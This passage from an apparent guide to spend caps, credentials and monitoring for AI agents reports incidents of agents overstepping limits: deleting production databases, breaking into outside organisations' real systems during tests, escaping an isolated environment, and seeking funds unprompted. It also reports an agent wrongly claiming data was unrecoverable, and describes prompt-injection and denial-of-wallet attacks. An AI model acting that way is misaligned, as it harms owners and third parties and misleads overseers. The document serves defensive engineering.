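Leon's company, Truffle Security, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included banks, security companies and Google itself. One Google key had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. The full number was probably higher, because the search covered only one archive.

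Truffle reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google first replied that the behaviour was intended, then reclassified it as a bug on 2 December. Google started to block the exposed keys from accessing Gemini and planned to make new AI Studio keys work only with Gemini.

Those measures came too late for some customers, or didn't reach them. *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum by a relative of the owner of a small Brazilian tyre shop, describes a $14,000 bill run up through the shop's Maps key in June 2026. According to the post, Google was going to require restrictions on all such keys nine days later. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation*, another customer blames a key created in 2018 for about $19,000 in charges. Both accounts are unverified.

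In this case, the company had not separated its credentials. Its website's map and its AI work shared a project, and the map's key could run up charges for both. Restricting the key to Maps or putting the map in a project without Gemini would have prevented the problem. A $50 cap on Gemini would have limited the bill, but the thief could still have read the owner's files.

### The $82,314 Gemini theft

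In February 2026, someone used a stolen API key to run up $82,314.44 in Gemini charges in 48 hours on the account of a Mexican software firm with three developers. The firm normally spent $180 a month. One of the developers described the theft on Reddit, and Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that he asked Google for spending caps on individual APIs.

How the thief got the key is unclear. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* notes conflicting claims about whether the firm had uploaded it to a public code repository; the developers disputed that it had. Several Reddit users suspected the flaw that Truffle had found. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) mentions the theft but says it was not known whether anyone had exploited that flaw.

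The key was no longer secret, or never had been, but the bill grew so large because no budget limited what the key could spend. Google offered request limits and spending alerts, but it didn't introduce spend caps in AI Studio until the following month. A cap in the firm's own gateway wouldn't have helped if the thief sent requests straight to Google.

The thief spent an average of about $29 a minute. At that rate, a $200 monthly cap would have stopped the theft in well under an hour, even with a ten-minute delay, and the firm would have lost less than $500. The firm would also have lost access to Gemini until someone raised the cap, which might have interrupted its product. That would have been minor compared with the bill, since the firm's developers feared that even a third of it could bankrupt the firm.

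Google's representative cited the company's shared responsibility policy, under which customers must protect their own credentials. The developer argued that such a jump was obvious abuse and that Google should have stopped it.

### How quickly thieves use leaked keys

Thieves can test a stolen key within half an hour, but they may wait days before using it heavily. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports findings by the security company Wiz, which investigated break-ins at platforms for building and running AI apps. At least 14 platforms reported incidents between October and early November 2026. In many cases, the intruders targeted environment variables, where customers had stored their AI keys.

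Wiz traced what happened to the keys of two companies:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| First unauthorised use | After 30 minutes | After 30 minutes |
| Start of heavy use | Fourth day | Seventh day |
| Calls during heavy use | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 1.7 million in 13 hours |
| Successful calls | About 90% | More than 1 million |

The early test tried keys from several organisations in a single request. Company A's key was then used for 14 to 120 calls a day, which Wiz interprets as checks that it still worked. Together, the two thefts cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

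Company B's key had some restrictions, but it still seems to have ended up in a group that resold access to AI models. Infobae doesn't report what the restrictions were, though they may have caused some of the failed calls.

Two companies are too few to establish a typical delay, but they show that a normal bill on the day after a break-in is weak evidence that the key is safe. Help Net Security reports that Google's investigators also found thieves testing keys with requests too small to trigger the victim's alerts. A $50 cap would limit the heavy use that follows these tests, though it wouldn't detect the tests themselves.

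### Credentials that expire

A short-lived credential stops working after a set time, often an hour or less. The agent's program first proves its identity to an issuing service, for example with a certificate from the cloud platform where it runs. The service gives it a temporary credential, and the program requests a new one before the old one expires. Anthropic accepts access tokens of this general kind as well as API keys. (These tokens have nothing to do with the pieces of text that models process.)

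If the two companies Wiz studied had used credentials that expired after an hour, the thieves' tests after 30 minutes could still have succeeded, but the heavy use four and seven days later would have failed.

A credential with a one-hour lifetime would still need a spend cap, because a faster thief could run up large charges in that time. Help Net Security describes an attacker who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a service that resells access to AI models. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with almost $1 million in charges, or about $125,000 an hour.

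Expiry also doesn't help if the thief can obtain new credentials. Someone who controls the machine where the agent runs may be able to request them as the agent does. An attacker who hijacks the agent itself doesn't need to steal credentials, because the agent's own program will keep renewing its access. The company has to stop the program or remove its right to receive new credentials, and also wait for the current credential to expire.

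### Revoking a key

After the owner revokes a key, the provider rejects it even if it has not expired. If 20 agents share a key, the owner has to interrupt all 20 to cut off one, which is another reason to give each agent its own key.

An employee's departure may or may not disable a key, depending on its type. The differences at Anthropic affect how a company should set up an agent:

| Type of key | What happens when a person leaves |
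|---|---|
| Personal key | Anthropic archives it when the person is removed from the organisation |
| Service account key | It keeps working even if the person who created it leaves |
| Older workspace key without an owner | It keeps working |

A service account key suits an agent that has to keep running after its developer leaves. But any copy the developer kept will also keep working, so the company should replace the key on the developer's last day.

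A customer in *Should all users have hard spending caps?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reported that a former developer with a grudge had used a key that still worked to consume 108 million tokens. The customer noticed because automatic payments had topped up the account twice in less than 24 hours, when they normally did so about once a month.

The company usually spent about $200 a month, and its OpenAI budget could only send alerts at the time. Revoking the key when the developer left would have prevented the abuse. A $250 cap would have limited it even if nobody remembered to revoke the key.

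Revocation may not take effect immediately. Anthropic says a personal or service account key stops working in a workspace "shortly after" its owner loses access, but doesn't say how long that takes. At the Mexican firm's average of $29 a minute, even a five-minute delay would cost about $145. A separate $50 cap for the agent would also limit the loss during that delay.

Archiving an Anthropic workspace disables every key created for it, which is useful if the owner doesn't know which key has leaked. The owner can't undo this and would have to set up a new workspace with new keys and a new cap. If each agent had its own workspace, the other 19 agents would keep running.

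The bill can also keep rising after a successful revocation, because charges for earlier requests arrive late. Tom's Hardware mentions a Japanese customer who reported that a $44,000 bill grew to $128,000 after they paused the API. Late billing data could explain the increase, but so could continued use. The owner can check whether a revoked key still works by sending a request with it.

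## What a spend cap does not protect against

A spend cap limits what an agent's owner pays for model calls, but an agent can do some of the worst damage in only one or two calls. Suppose the email agent sends the model 20,000 input tokens and receives a 500-token reply. At $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, the call costs $0.09, so a $10 cap allows 111 such calls. If the first call makes the agent send a confidential file to a stranger, the cap won't prevent it, because $9.91 of the budget is still left.

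A lower cap wouldn't help much. The agent's ordinary work costs $5 a day, enough to pay for 55 of these calls, so any budget that covers that work also covers the harmful call. The size of the file hardly affects the cost. If the mail tool attaches files by name, the model only has to write the name, whether the file holds one customer's address or the whole customer list.

A cap does limit harm that takes many calls. If the agent had to make a separate $0.09 call to copy each customer record, a $10 cap would stop it after 111 records.

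### Data theft

Injected instructions can make an agent hand over data as well as waste money. *Indirect Prompt Injection Is Now a Real-World AI Security Threat* (Freestone, 2026) describes reports from researchers at Google and the security company Forcepoint that attackers were hiding instructions in web pages, documents and emails to attack AI systems in everyday use. The consequences included stolen data and credentials.

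Data theft can be very quick. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data. The flaw has been fixed, and there is no known use of it against customers. In a demonstration by the security company Check Point, ChatGPT passed a user's email to an attacker "within a single ordinary turn" (TechRadar, *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*). A turn, which is one user message and the reply to it, may involve several model calls, but they would normally cost cents. OpenAI has closed the route that Check Point used.

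*Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft* (Schneier on Security, 2025) uses Willison's list of three conditions that make this kind of theft possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. The email agent meets all three because it looks up customer records, reads strangers' messages and writes replies.

Taking away any one of three abilities would block the theft: reading strangers' messages, accessing data, or sending messages. The email agent has to read strangers' messages, so its owner needs to restrict one of the other two. Allowing it to reply only to the original sender isn't enough, because the sender may be the attacker. It would be safer to let the agent open only the records that belong to the sender's verified account, and to have a person approve every attachment. Network restrictions, which let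 the agent's machine connect only to approved addresses, block other ways of sending the data out.

Cline, which makes a coding agent, used an AI agent to sort bug reports and let it run commands. Anyone could file a report, and according to Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, instructions in one could therefore expose the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. On 17 February 2026, someone used one of those credentials, which had been stolen, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw on users' machines. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew it.

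Rizwan reports that the unauthorised version contained no malicious code and that nobody took users' data. The outcome could have been far worse, and a spend cap would have made no difference, because reading one bug report costs a few cents at most. Cline removed the sorting agent and decided to give future automation read-only access, with no ability to run commands.

Cline also deleted the wrong credential when replacing its credentials, so the exposed one kept working for another eight days. The management page showed no active credentials, so the staff believed they had succeeded. Cline now tests whether an old credential still works instead of relying on the page.

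Agents can leak data without an attacker, too. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* reports findings by the security company Glow. Developers had asked coding agents to add screenshots to private code projects, but the agents' tools couldn't attach images there, so the agents put the images in public projects and linked to them. Some of the screenshots contained financial data or showed products months before their release.

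A smaller case comes from a security vendor. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that exposed live passwords over ten sessions. A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing in either case. The owners could have prevented the screenshot leak by denying the agents permission to create or write to public projects, and the password leak by keeping live passwords off the machine where the assistant ran.

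### Deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The project was under a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes, but nothing seems to have enforced it. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it by hand.

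Replit responded by automatically separating developers' test databases from live ones. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without it changing anything.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The company used Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent deleted the company's production database and backups in nine seconds, with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway. Some rental companies couldn't find the records of customers arriving to collect their cars.

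Anthropic's lowest tier allows spending of at most $16 a minute on Opus 5.5, so nine seconds of use would cost no more than $2.40. The deletion request went to Railway, so it didn't count towards any cap at the model provider.

Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* explains that the agent was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its credentials. To fix this, it used a Railway token, which is similar to an API key. The token was intended for a limited purpose but gave broad access. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side, says the agent found the token on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project.

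Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover data from the previous few months, but Abdelwahab writes that Railway restored the database and the customer has all its data back. Techzine may have published before the restoration.

Railway has changed the function that the agent called. Deletions through its API used to be immediate and permanent, while the same deletions on its website could be undone for 48 hours. Both now have the 48-hour delay. A delay like this protects the data even when the agent has more access than it should, if somebody notices in time.

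Narrow permissions are the first control against destructive actions. The email agent needs to read and label messages, so its credential shouldn't allow it to delete them. Backups belong in an account that the agent's credentials can't access. Techzine points out that safety rules in a prompt are not enforceable controls. The freeze in Lemkin's project had the same weakness.

Some agents have to delete things as part of their job. A person should approve deletions that can't be undone, but the agent can handle reversible ones alone. Someone who has to approve 100 routine actions a day will soon stop reading them, so agents shouldn't need approval for everything. Deletions can do serious damage outside software companies too. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* covers an agent with access to a production server that reportedly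 erased a finished season.

### Costs on other bills

A model provider's cap covers only that provider's charges within the cap's scope. An agent with suitable tools can also rent cloud servers, buy data or pay with a company card, and those charges go to other accounts. Suppose a single $0.09 call leads an agent to start 20 servers on Friday evening, at $3 an hour each. If nobody notices for 60 hours, the servers cost $3,600.

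Reaching the model cap doesn't turn the servers off. It may even keep them running, if the agent was supposed to shut them down at the end of its task and can no longer call the model. Google's caps in Cloud Billing can cover a few services besides models, but according to Google Cloud, they don't pause computing and storage resources that are already running, and these continue to add charges. The caps also don't apply to subscriptions.

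An agent may look for money without anyone telling it to. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. The model tried several ways to get funds for one, failed, and then found an email service that didn't require a number. Nobody lost money, but someone might have if the machine had held a saved payment card. The accounting agent's $50,000 bill may also have included cloud services other than the model.

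Every account that an agent can charge needs its own limit. For purchases, the limit could be a prepaid card with a small balance, or a payment service that blocks spending over a set amount, like the one AWS offers. For servers, the owner can set a maximum number and an automatic shutdown time. The email agent doesn't need to buy or rent anything, so its owner should leave out those permissions.

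### Harm to outsiders

The search for a phone number was part of a much more serious incident. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find hidden information. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

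Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public registry, believing the registry was part of the exercise. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In another incident, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued even after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real.

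In the third incident, a model that Anthropic was testing internally scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped on its own when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

A cap might have ended the long scan earlier, but a test of what a model can do needs a generous budget. The outside organisations had no such protection because Anthropic controlled the spending on the tests. They also had no bill that might have alerted them, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

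The relevant control is a tested network restriction. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet before the tests began, and watching the logs during them, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Even a properly isolated environment can fail. Nine days before Anthropic published its findings, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped one through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Live monitoring is therefore useful even when the network restrictions seem to work.

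### Stolen computing time and an attacker's own key

A cap limits the theft of computing time but doesn't prevent it. Zhang and colleagues cite LeechHijack, a study in which a tool's replies made an agent do unauthorised work alongside its owner's task. The email agent normally spends $150 of its $200 monthly cap, so an attacker could use nearly $50 of model time every month, or almost $600 a year, without interrupting the agent's service. The owner can reduce this risk by approving each outside tool before the agent may use it, and by checking whether ordinary tasks have become more expensive.

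A spend cap on the company's key doesn't apply to requests that an attacker sends with a different key, even if those requests contain the company's data. A gateway can block these requests if all model traffic has to pass through it and it accepts only credentials the company has issued.

### Using up the cap on purpose

An attacker can use the spend cap to put the email agent out of action. Zhang and colleagues point out that a denial-of-wallet attack, which keeps running up the bill when there is no budget, can use up the permitted spending when there is one and interrupt the agent's work.

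If a compromised tool made each message cost $3.40, as in the worst attack in the study, an attacker could send 59 emails on the first of the month, at almost no cost, and stop the agent from answering customers until the next month. Any other agent in the same scope would stop as well.

When a Cloud Billing cap takes effect, Google's customers can lose access to services they have already committed to pay for. Some companies promise to buy a certain amount of a service in return for a discount, and Google Cloud pauses that usage along with the rest.

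The owner can restore service by raising the cap, but this also gives the attacker more money to spend. If the owner adds $100 without blocking the attack, another 30 messages will use it up. With customers waiting for answers, the owner may be tempted to raise the cap first and investigate later. It is safer to cut off the compromised tool or the sender before raising the cap.

Shorter budget periods make the outage shorter. The table shows what happens if every hostile message costs $3.40 and the cap stops spending exactly at the set amount. It leaves out the agent's ordinary work.

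| Cap | Hostile messages needed | Longest outage from one attack | Highest spending in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 a month | 59 | Almost a month | $200 |
| $10 a day | 3 | Almost a day | $300 |
| $1 an hour | 1 | Almost an hour | $720 |

A shorter cap period shortens the outage, but it also makes the cap easier to exhaust, and an attacker who keeps coming back can cause a larger bill. It leaves less room for normal variation too. The agent handles 100 messages for $5 on an average day, or 5 cents each, so a cap of $1 an hour allows 20 messages. If 30 customers each send a message between nine and ten in the morning, the last ten have to wait even though there was no attack.

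The owner could combine the $10 daily cap with the $200 monthly one. A single attack would then stop the agent for less than a day, and spending could not exceed $200 a month, but an attacker who returned every day could exhaust the monthly budget in 20 days. The owner would need a gateway to enforce the daily cap.

A reserve budget protects essential work by setting aside money that an attacker can't easily spend. Suppose the email agent spends $2 a day on messages from existing customers and $3 on messages from strangers. The company could run a separate copy of the agent for each group, each in its own project, with a cap of $80 for existing customers and $120 for strangers. An attacker writing as a stranger could stop the strangers' copy with 36 messages, but existing customers would still get answers.

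This arrangement wastes some of the budget. If processing strangers' mail costs $130 in a busy month and customers' mail costs the usual $60, a single $200 cap would cover the $190 total. With separate caps, the copy that handles strangers' mail stops at $120 while the other has $20 left over.

The company also has to decide which copy gets each message before either model reads it. Sorting by the sender's address is easy, but attackers can forge addresses or take over a customer's account. Messages sent through a form that requires customers to log in would be harder to fake. The two copies should not share a tool that an attacker might control, such as the outside company directory, because a compromised directory could use up both budgets.

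A reserve also has to fit under any organisation-wide cap. In the company with 20 agents, an attacker who exhausted seven agents' budgets would trigger the organisation's $600 cap and stop the essential work too. Raising that cap to $1,000 would guarantee every agent its $50, but the company would lose its extra protection against a fault that affects all 20 agents.

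## How caps work with alerts and monitoring

A cap limits what a runaway agent can cost while nobody is watching. Alerts and monitoring help someone stop the agent earlier, often for much less money. If r is the burn rate in dollars per minute and t is the number of minutes until someone notices the problem and stops the agent, the loss without a cap is

loss = r·t

With a cap, the loss is at most r·t or the cap plus the overshoot (B + r·d + c·m), whichever is smaller.

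*A billing alert is not a spending limit* (Heaton, 2026) gives the example of an alert that arrives at midnight on a Saturday and goes unread until Monday. If someone reads it at nine on Monday morning, t is 33 hours. The table uses the $200 cap from earlier, with a ten-minute delay and 20 requests of up to $1 in progress.

| | Fast loop, $12 a minute | Slow loop, $0.10 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops the agent after ten minutes | $120 | $1 |
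| Nobody acts for 33 hours, no cap | $23,760 | $198 |
| Nobody acts for 33 hours, $200 cap | Up to $340 | $198 |

The $200 cap stops the fast loop after about 28 minutes. A person who stops it sooner keeps the loss lower than the cap would. The cap doesn't affect the slow loop that weekend, because the agent spends less than $200.

### How much warning an alert gives

An alert at 80% of a $200 cap goes out when the agent has spent $160. An operator then has 3.3 minutes to stop a fast loop spending $12 a minute before it uses the remaining $40, or almost seven hours to stop a slow one spending $0.10 a minute.

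Providers warn customers at different percentages of a cap. Google Cloud sends emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of a Cloud Billing cap, and customers can't change these thresholds. Claude Code shows warnings at 75% and 95% of a developer's cap when it runs through Anthropic's gateway. In September 2026, Amazon announced spend limits for whole AWS projects, with warnings at 50%, 75% and 90%, although Heaton noted in October that only some customers had them.

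| Alert | Left of $200 | Time left at $12 a minute | Time left at $0.10 a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 | 8.3 minutes | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 75% | $50 | 4.2 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 80% | $40 | 3.3 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 90% | $20 | 1.7 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 95% | $10 | 50 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |

These times assume the provider's spending total is current. If the total is ten minutes old, the 80% alert for the fast loop goes out when the agent has already spent $280. The owner still gets the alert 3.3 minutes before the first refusal, but by then the agent is $80 over the cap.

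If the burn rate is known, the owner can set the alert threshold at the cap minus what the agent would spend before the owner responds. With a $200 cap, an agent that spends $1 a minute, and an owner who needs 30 minutes to respond, the alert should go out at $170. At $12 a minute, the agent would spend $360 in those 30 minutes, which is more than the cap, so no threshold would be early enough.

An early threshold also produces alerts in normal months. The email agent spends $5 a day, so it passes 50% of its cap on the 20th of every month. After a few months, the owner will probably stop opening the alerts. An alert on the 3rd would be alarming, but its subject line may look identical to the routine ones.

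Alerts also have to reach someone who can judge them. Google's go to billing administrators and project owners, who may not know what the agent is supposed to be doing. Claude Code's warnings appear on the developer's screen, which doesn't help if the agent is running overnight. Those warnings use figures from headers, short pieces of data that Anthropic's gateway attaches to each successful response. An unattended program could read the same headers and send its own alert. The gateway omits the headers when it can't reach its database and lets requests through unchecked, so the program could also send an alert when they are missing.

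### Alarms on the rate of spending

A fast loop needs an alarm based on the rate of spending, because by the time the monthly total looks unusual, most of the money has gone. Suppose the email agent's owner adds two alarms, one for $1 of spending in any ten minutes and one for $10 in any 24 hours. The agent handles about 100 messages a day at 5 cents each, so ordinary email would set off the first alarm only if the agent handled 20 messages in ten minutes.

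The table shows when each control would respond if the agent started from zero and the totals were always up to date.

| Burn rate | $1 in ten minutes | $10 in a day | 80% alert | $200 cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 a minute | 5 seconds | 50 seconds | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |
| $1 a minute | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 2 hours 40 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| $0.10 a minute | 10 minutes | 1 hour 40 minutes | 27 hours | 33 hours |
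| $0.02 a minute | Never | 8 hours 20 minutes | 5.6 days | 6.9 days |

The improvement is just as large for the growing loop described earlier, in which every call costs more than the last. The agent's spending passes $1 on its 19th call, after about three minutes. The owner would then have about 49 minutes before the cap took effect, instead of the five and a half minutes that the 80% alert gives.

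*Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) describes "early anomalies", a feature that compares a project's daily AI costs with a baseline that Google calculates from the project's history. The customer doesn't have to choose a threshold. When a service's costs are abnormal, the alert lists the three billing items that contributed most. Nambi suggests using these alerts to decide which services need a cap.

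Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* says the estimates behind these alerts are nearly live but give daily figures for each service. The alerts should therefore be good at detecting an agent that costs $30 a day instead of $5, but much less dependable for one that spends $200 in 17 minutes. A new project also has little spending history to compare with. Nambi gives no figures for missed or false alarms.

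During the theft from the Mexican software firm, its spending jumped from about $6 a day to about $41,000. Even a simple alarm set at ten times the normal daily rate would have gone off within minutes if Google had counted the charges that quickly. An agent's owner can get faster figures from a gateway, which records the cost of each call as it finishes.

An alarm can also pause the agent automatically. If the agent spends $12 a minute, waiting 20 minutes for a person to respond costs $240, while pausing it within 30 seconds limits the cost to $6. But a false alarm would then stop useful work, so the owner might let the ten-minute alarm pause the agent and have the daily alarm only send a message.

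### How METR lost a key for three weeks

In March 2026, an attacker stole an API key from METR, an AI safety research organisation, and used it for three weeks (METR, 2026). The usage would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR free credits.

The incident began on a researcher's personal server, rented from Amazon, which ran AI agents and held a key for METR's general account. The researcher had deliberately made the server accessible from the internet, behind a Google login. A model had written much of the app that managed the agents, and a flaw in the app silently turned off the login, leaving the server open to anyone for several days.

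METR suspects that the attacker searched lists of newly registered websites for names related to language models or agents. After finding the server, the attacker asked an agent for its API key, and the agent revealed it. The attacker also added a login credential to the server to keep access.

METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed the usage:

- Its staff routinely ran large evaluations. They were used to heavy token use and to odd errors about rate limits, many of which didn't reflect high usage.
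- Its internal dashboard didn't show data on rate-limited requests to all users.
- It wasn't paying for the tokens, so no bill set a natural ceiling, and at the time it had no way to put a spending limit on a key of this kind.

The $600,000 averages about $28,600 a day over 21 days, or $20 a minute. At that rate, a $5,000 daily cap would have taken effect after a little over four hours each day. If nobody had investigated the refused requests, the thief could have returned every day and used $105,000 in three weeks, which is less than a fifth of the actual amount but still a large loss. If someone had investigated on the first day and revoked the key, the loss would have been about $5,000.

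METR's evaluations might sometimes need more than $5,000 in a day. A separate key for each project would help, because a key on one researcher's server would need only a small budget, and heavy use of it would stand out from the rest of METR's traffic. Token use covered by free credits also needs to be counted at list price, because the amount owed would have stayed at zero throughout and an alert based on it would not have gone off.

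Once METR's staff realised that the extra usage wasn't from an evaluation, they traced it to the server. They revoked the researcher's access, shut the server down and replaced every credential on it. METR and its security consultants found no sign that the attacker had taken anything except the one key.

METR then changed its rules on putting its credentials on outside machines and introduced a security review for apps that researchers publish. It extended its monitoring, worked to remove alerts that were only noise, and added spend alerts to keys where it could. After a second group of attackers probed its systems in May, it also began monitoring for unusual use of API keys and made its credentials expire sooner. METR doesn't report how well these measures work. It lists spend alerts but no caps, so someone still has to read the alerts and act.

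Other thefts have been faster. According to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*, Google's investigators found that some victims had more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. At that rate, each hour before someone notices costs over $4,000. Most victims also pay for the tokens used on their keys. After thieves took keys from customers of the hosting company Railway in October 2026, Amazon and Google began giving refunds, while OpenRouter enforced its no-refund policy. Railway promised to cover any charges the providers didn't refund.

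### Refusals as a signal

When an API refuses a call because spending has reached a limit, the refusal is often the owner's first clear evidence of a fault. METR's experience shows how easily people can miss this refusal among other errors. The program that runs the agent should therefore detect a spending refusal, stop making calls and notify a person.

Recognising one takes some care, because the error number alone isn't enough.

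| What the customer has reached | Error number | How to recognise it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project limit | 429 | Code `project_spend_limit_exceeded` |
| OpenAI organisation limit | 429 | Code `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` |
| OpenAI rate limit | 429 | Message about requests or tokens; sometimes a waiting time |
| Anthropic limit set by the customer | 400 | Message that usage has reached the specified limit, with the date access resumes |
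| Anthropic's own monthly cap for the customer's tier | 429 | Same error type as a rate limit, but no waiting time |
| Cap in Anthropic's gateway | 429 | Type `billing_error` and an instruction not to retry |

OpenAI's *Error codes* warns that its billing errors can share one broad type, `insufficient_quota`, which doesn't identify the limit either.

Anthropic's error 400 could mislead a program in a different way. A 400 usually means the request itself is wrong, so a program might shorten the prompt and try again. Anthropic says the limit on the Claude Code workspace works differently and can produce a 429 with a waiting time.

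Many programs automatically retry after hitting a rate limit, which is the right response when the limit is temporary. Anthropic's official software libraries retry twice by default. They may also retry when Anthropic's monthly tier cap blocks a call, because the error type is the same. Each blocked call would then become three failed requests. Refused requests shouldn't cost anything, but they fill the logs with errors that look temporary.

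Several coding agents have kept retrying after running out of quota. Codex retried after an "insufficient quota" error until a developer at OpenAI, etraut-openai, made that error end the run. The developer thought this behavior could explain some of the bug reports about erratic retries. Crush, another coding agent, had a similar fix, titled *fix(openai): 429 insuffice not retry*. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now retries after temporary rate limits but not when a gateway refuses a request because of a spending limit.

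The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes a more expensive failure, based on a user's July 2025 bug report about Claude Code. The user reported a session that consumed 1.67 billion tokens in five hours and estimated the cost at $16,000 to $50,000. One listed cause was that 253 "usage limit" errors had not stopped the loop. This is a second-hand account of one user's estimate, and it doesn't explain why some requests continued to succeed, but it illustrates why a program should stop at the first such error.

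### Who should lift the cap

Someone who understands the agent's work should find out why it reached the cap before anyone raises or removes the cap. If the person with permission to change the cap works in finance and can't see the agent's logs, the two should decide together.

The investigator can compare the bill with the work done. The email agent normally costs about 5 cents a message, so this comparison makes the main causes fairly easy to tell apart.

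| What the investigator finds | Likely cause | What to do before restoring service |
|---|---|---|
| Three times the mail, still 5 cents a message | A busy period | Raise the cap |
| The same tool call hundreds of times | A runaway loop | Stop the agent and fix the fault |
| Normal mail, but long replies from one tool and a much higher cost per message | A compromised tool | Cut off the tool |
| More requests on the provider's records than in the agent's log | A stolen key, or a second copy of the agent | Revoke the key and look for the other user |

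Some systems make it easier to restore service than to investigate. Google's alert at 100% includes instructions for lifting the cap, which takes a few clicks. Anthropic's gateway lets the administrator add a sentence to every refusal, which a company could use to name the person who has to approve more spending.

Automatic resets are convenient when a service runs out of budget through ordinary use, but they can also let a runaway loop resume before anyone has looked at it. In the test version of spend caps that Google released in July, a service stayed blocked until someone lifted the cap by hand. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026) lists automatic monthly resets among the additions in the final version.

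### Limits that stop an attack within a task

An agent's program can also check for problems after every tool reply, before it pays to send the reply to the model. Zhang and colleagues, whose attack measurements appeared earlier, tested four limits of this kind against denial-of-wallet attacks: prompt size, prompt growth from one call to the next, number of tool calls and total cost. The program ends the session when it reaches any of these limits.

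The researchers tried three settings:

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Growth since the last call, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth compared with the first prompt | 2 times | 3 times | 10 times |
| Rounds of tool calls in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
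| Tool calls in one round | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Cost of the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The comparison with the first prompt applies only if the prompt has grown by more than 2,000 tokens since the last call. Without that condition, a session that began with a ten-word question would set off the alarm almost immediately.

The researchers replayed recordings of 41 attacks under all three settings, and the limits stopped the attack in all 123 cases. The growth limit usually triggered first. When the researchers removed it, the other limits still stopped every attack, but five of the six attack types cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before they were stopped.

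Recorded attackers can't change their behaviour in response to a defence, so perfect results in a replay are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers therefore built six sequences that stayed below the growth limit and one that did not. The other limits stopped those six, and no sequence cost more than 10.5 cents. Of 25 live attacks, the limits stopped 23 before the next model call, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large.

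The moderate growth limit wrongly stopped 2 of 1,050 ordinary short tasks, and a fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens per prompt stopped none. The fixed ceiling also caught all the attacks in that comparison, but only after about a quarter of an attack had got through, compared with about 5% for a slightly adjusted growth limit.

Longer tasks were a bigger problem. The moderate limit on rounds of tool calls interrupted all 60 legitimate tasks that needed 8 to 12 steps. Changing the rule to allow many rounds as long as the prompt didn't grow abnormally removed those interruptions, but the 10-cent cost limit still stopped seven of the 60 tasks early.

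The email agent would have the same difficulty. Its loop adds only 1,000 tokens at each step, so the growth limit wouldn't stop it. The moderate cost limit would end the loop after four calls, but it would also cut off the handling of an ordinary complaint, which takes five calls and costs 14 cents. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to choose limits that suit their own tasks instead of copying the ones in the study.

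### Paying for verified progress

Zhang and colleagues also tried raising the spending limit only as a task progressed. Each session started with a limit of 10 cents. The program raised it to 13 cents when the agent had completed seven of ten milestones, and to 16 cents when it had completed all ten and only had to deliver its answer. The program checked the milestones itself, so neither the model nor a tool could obtain more money by claiming progress.

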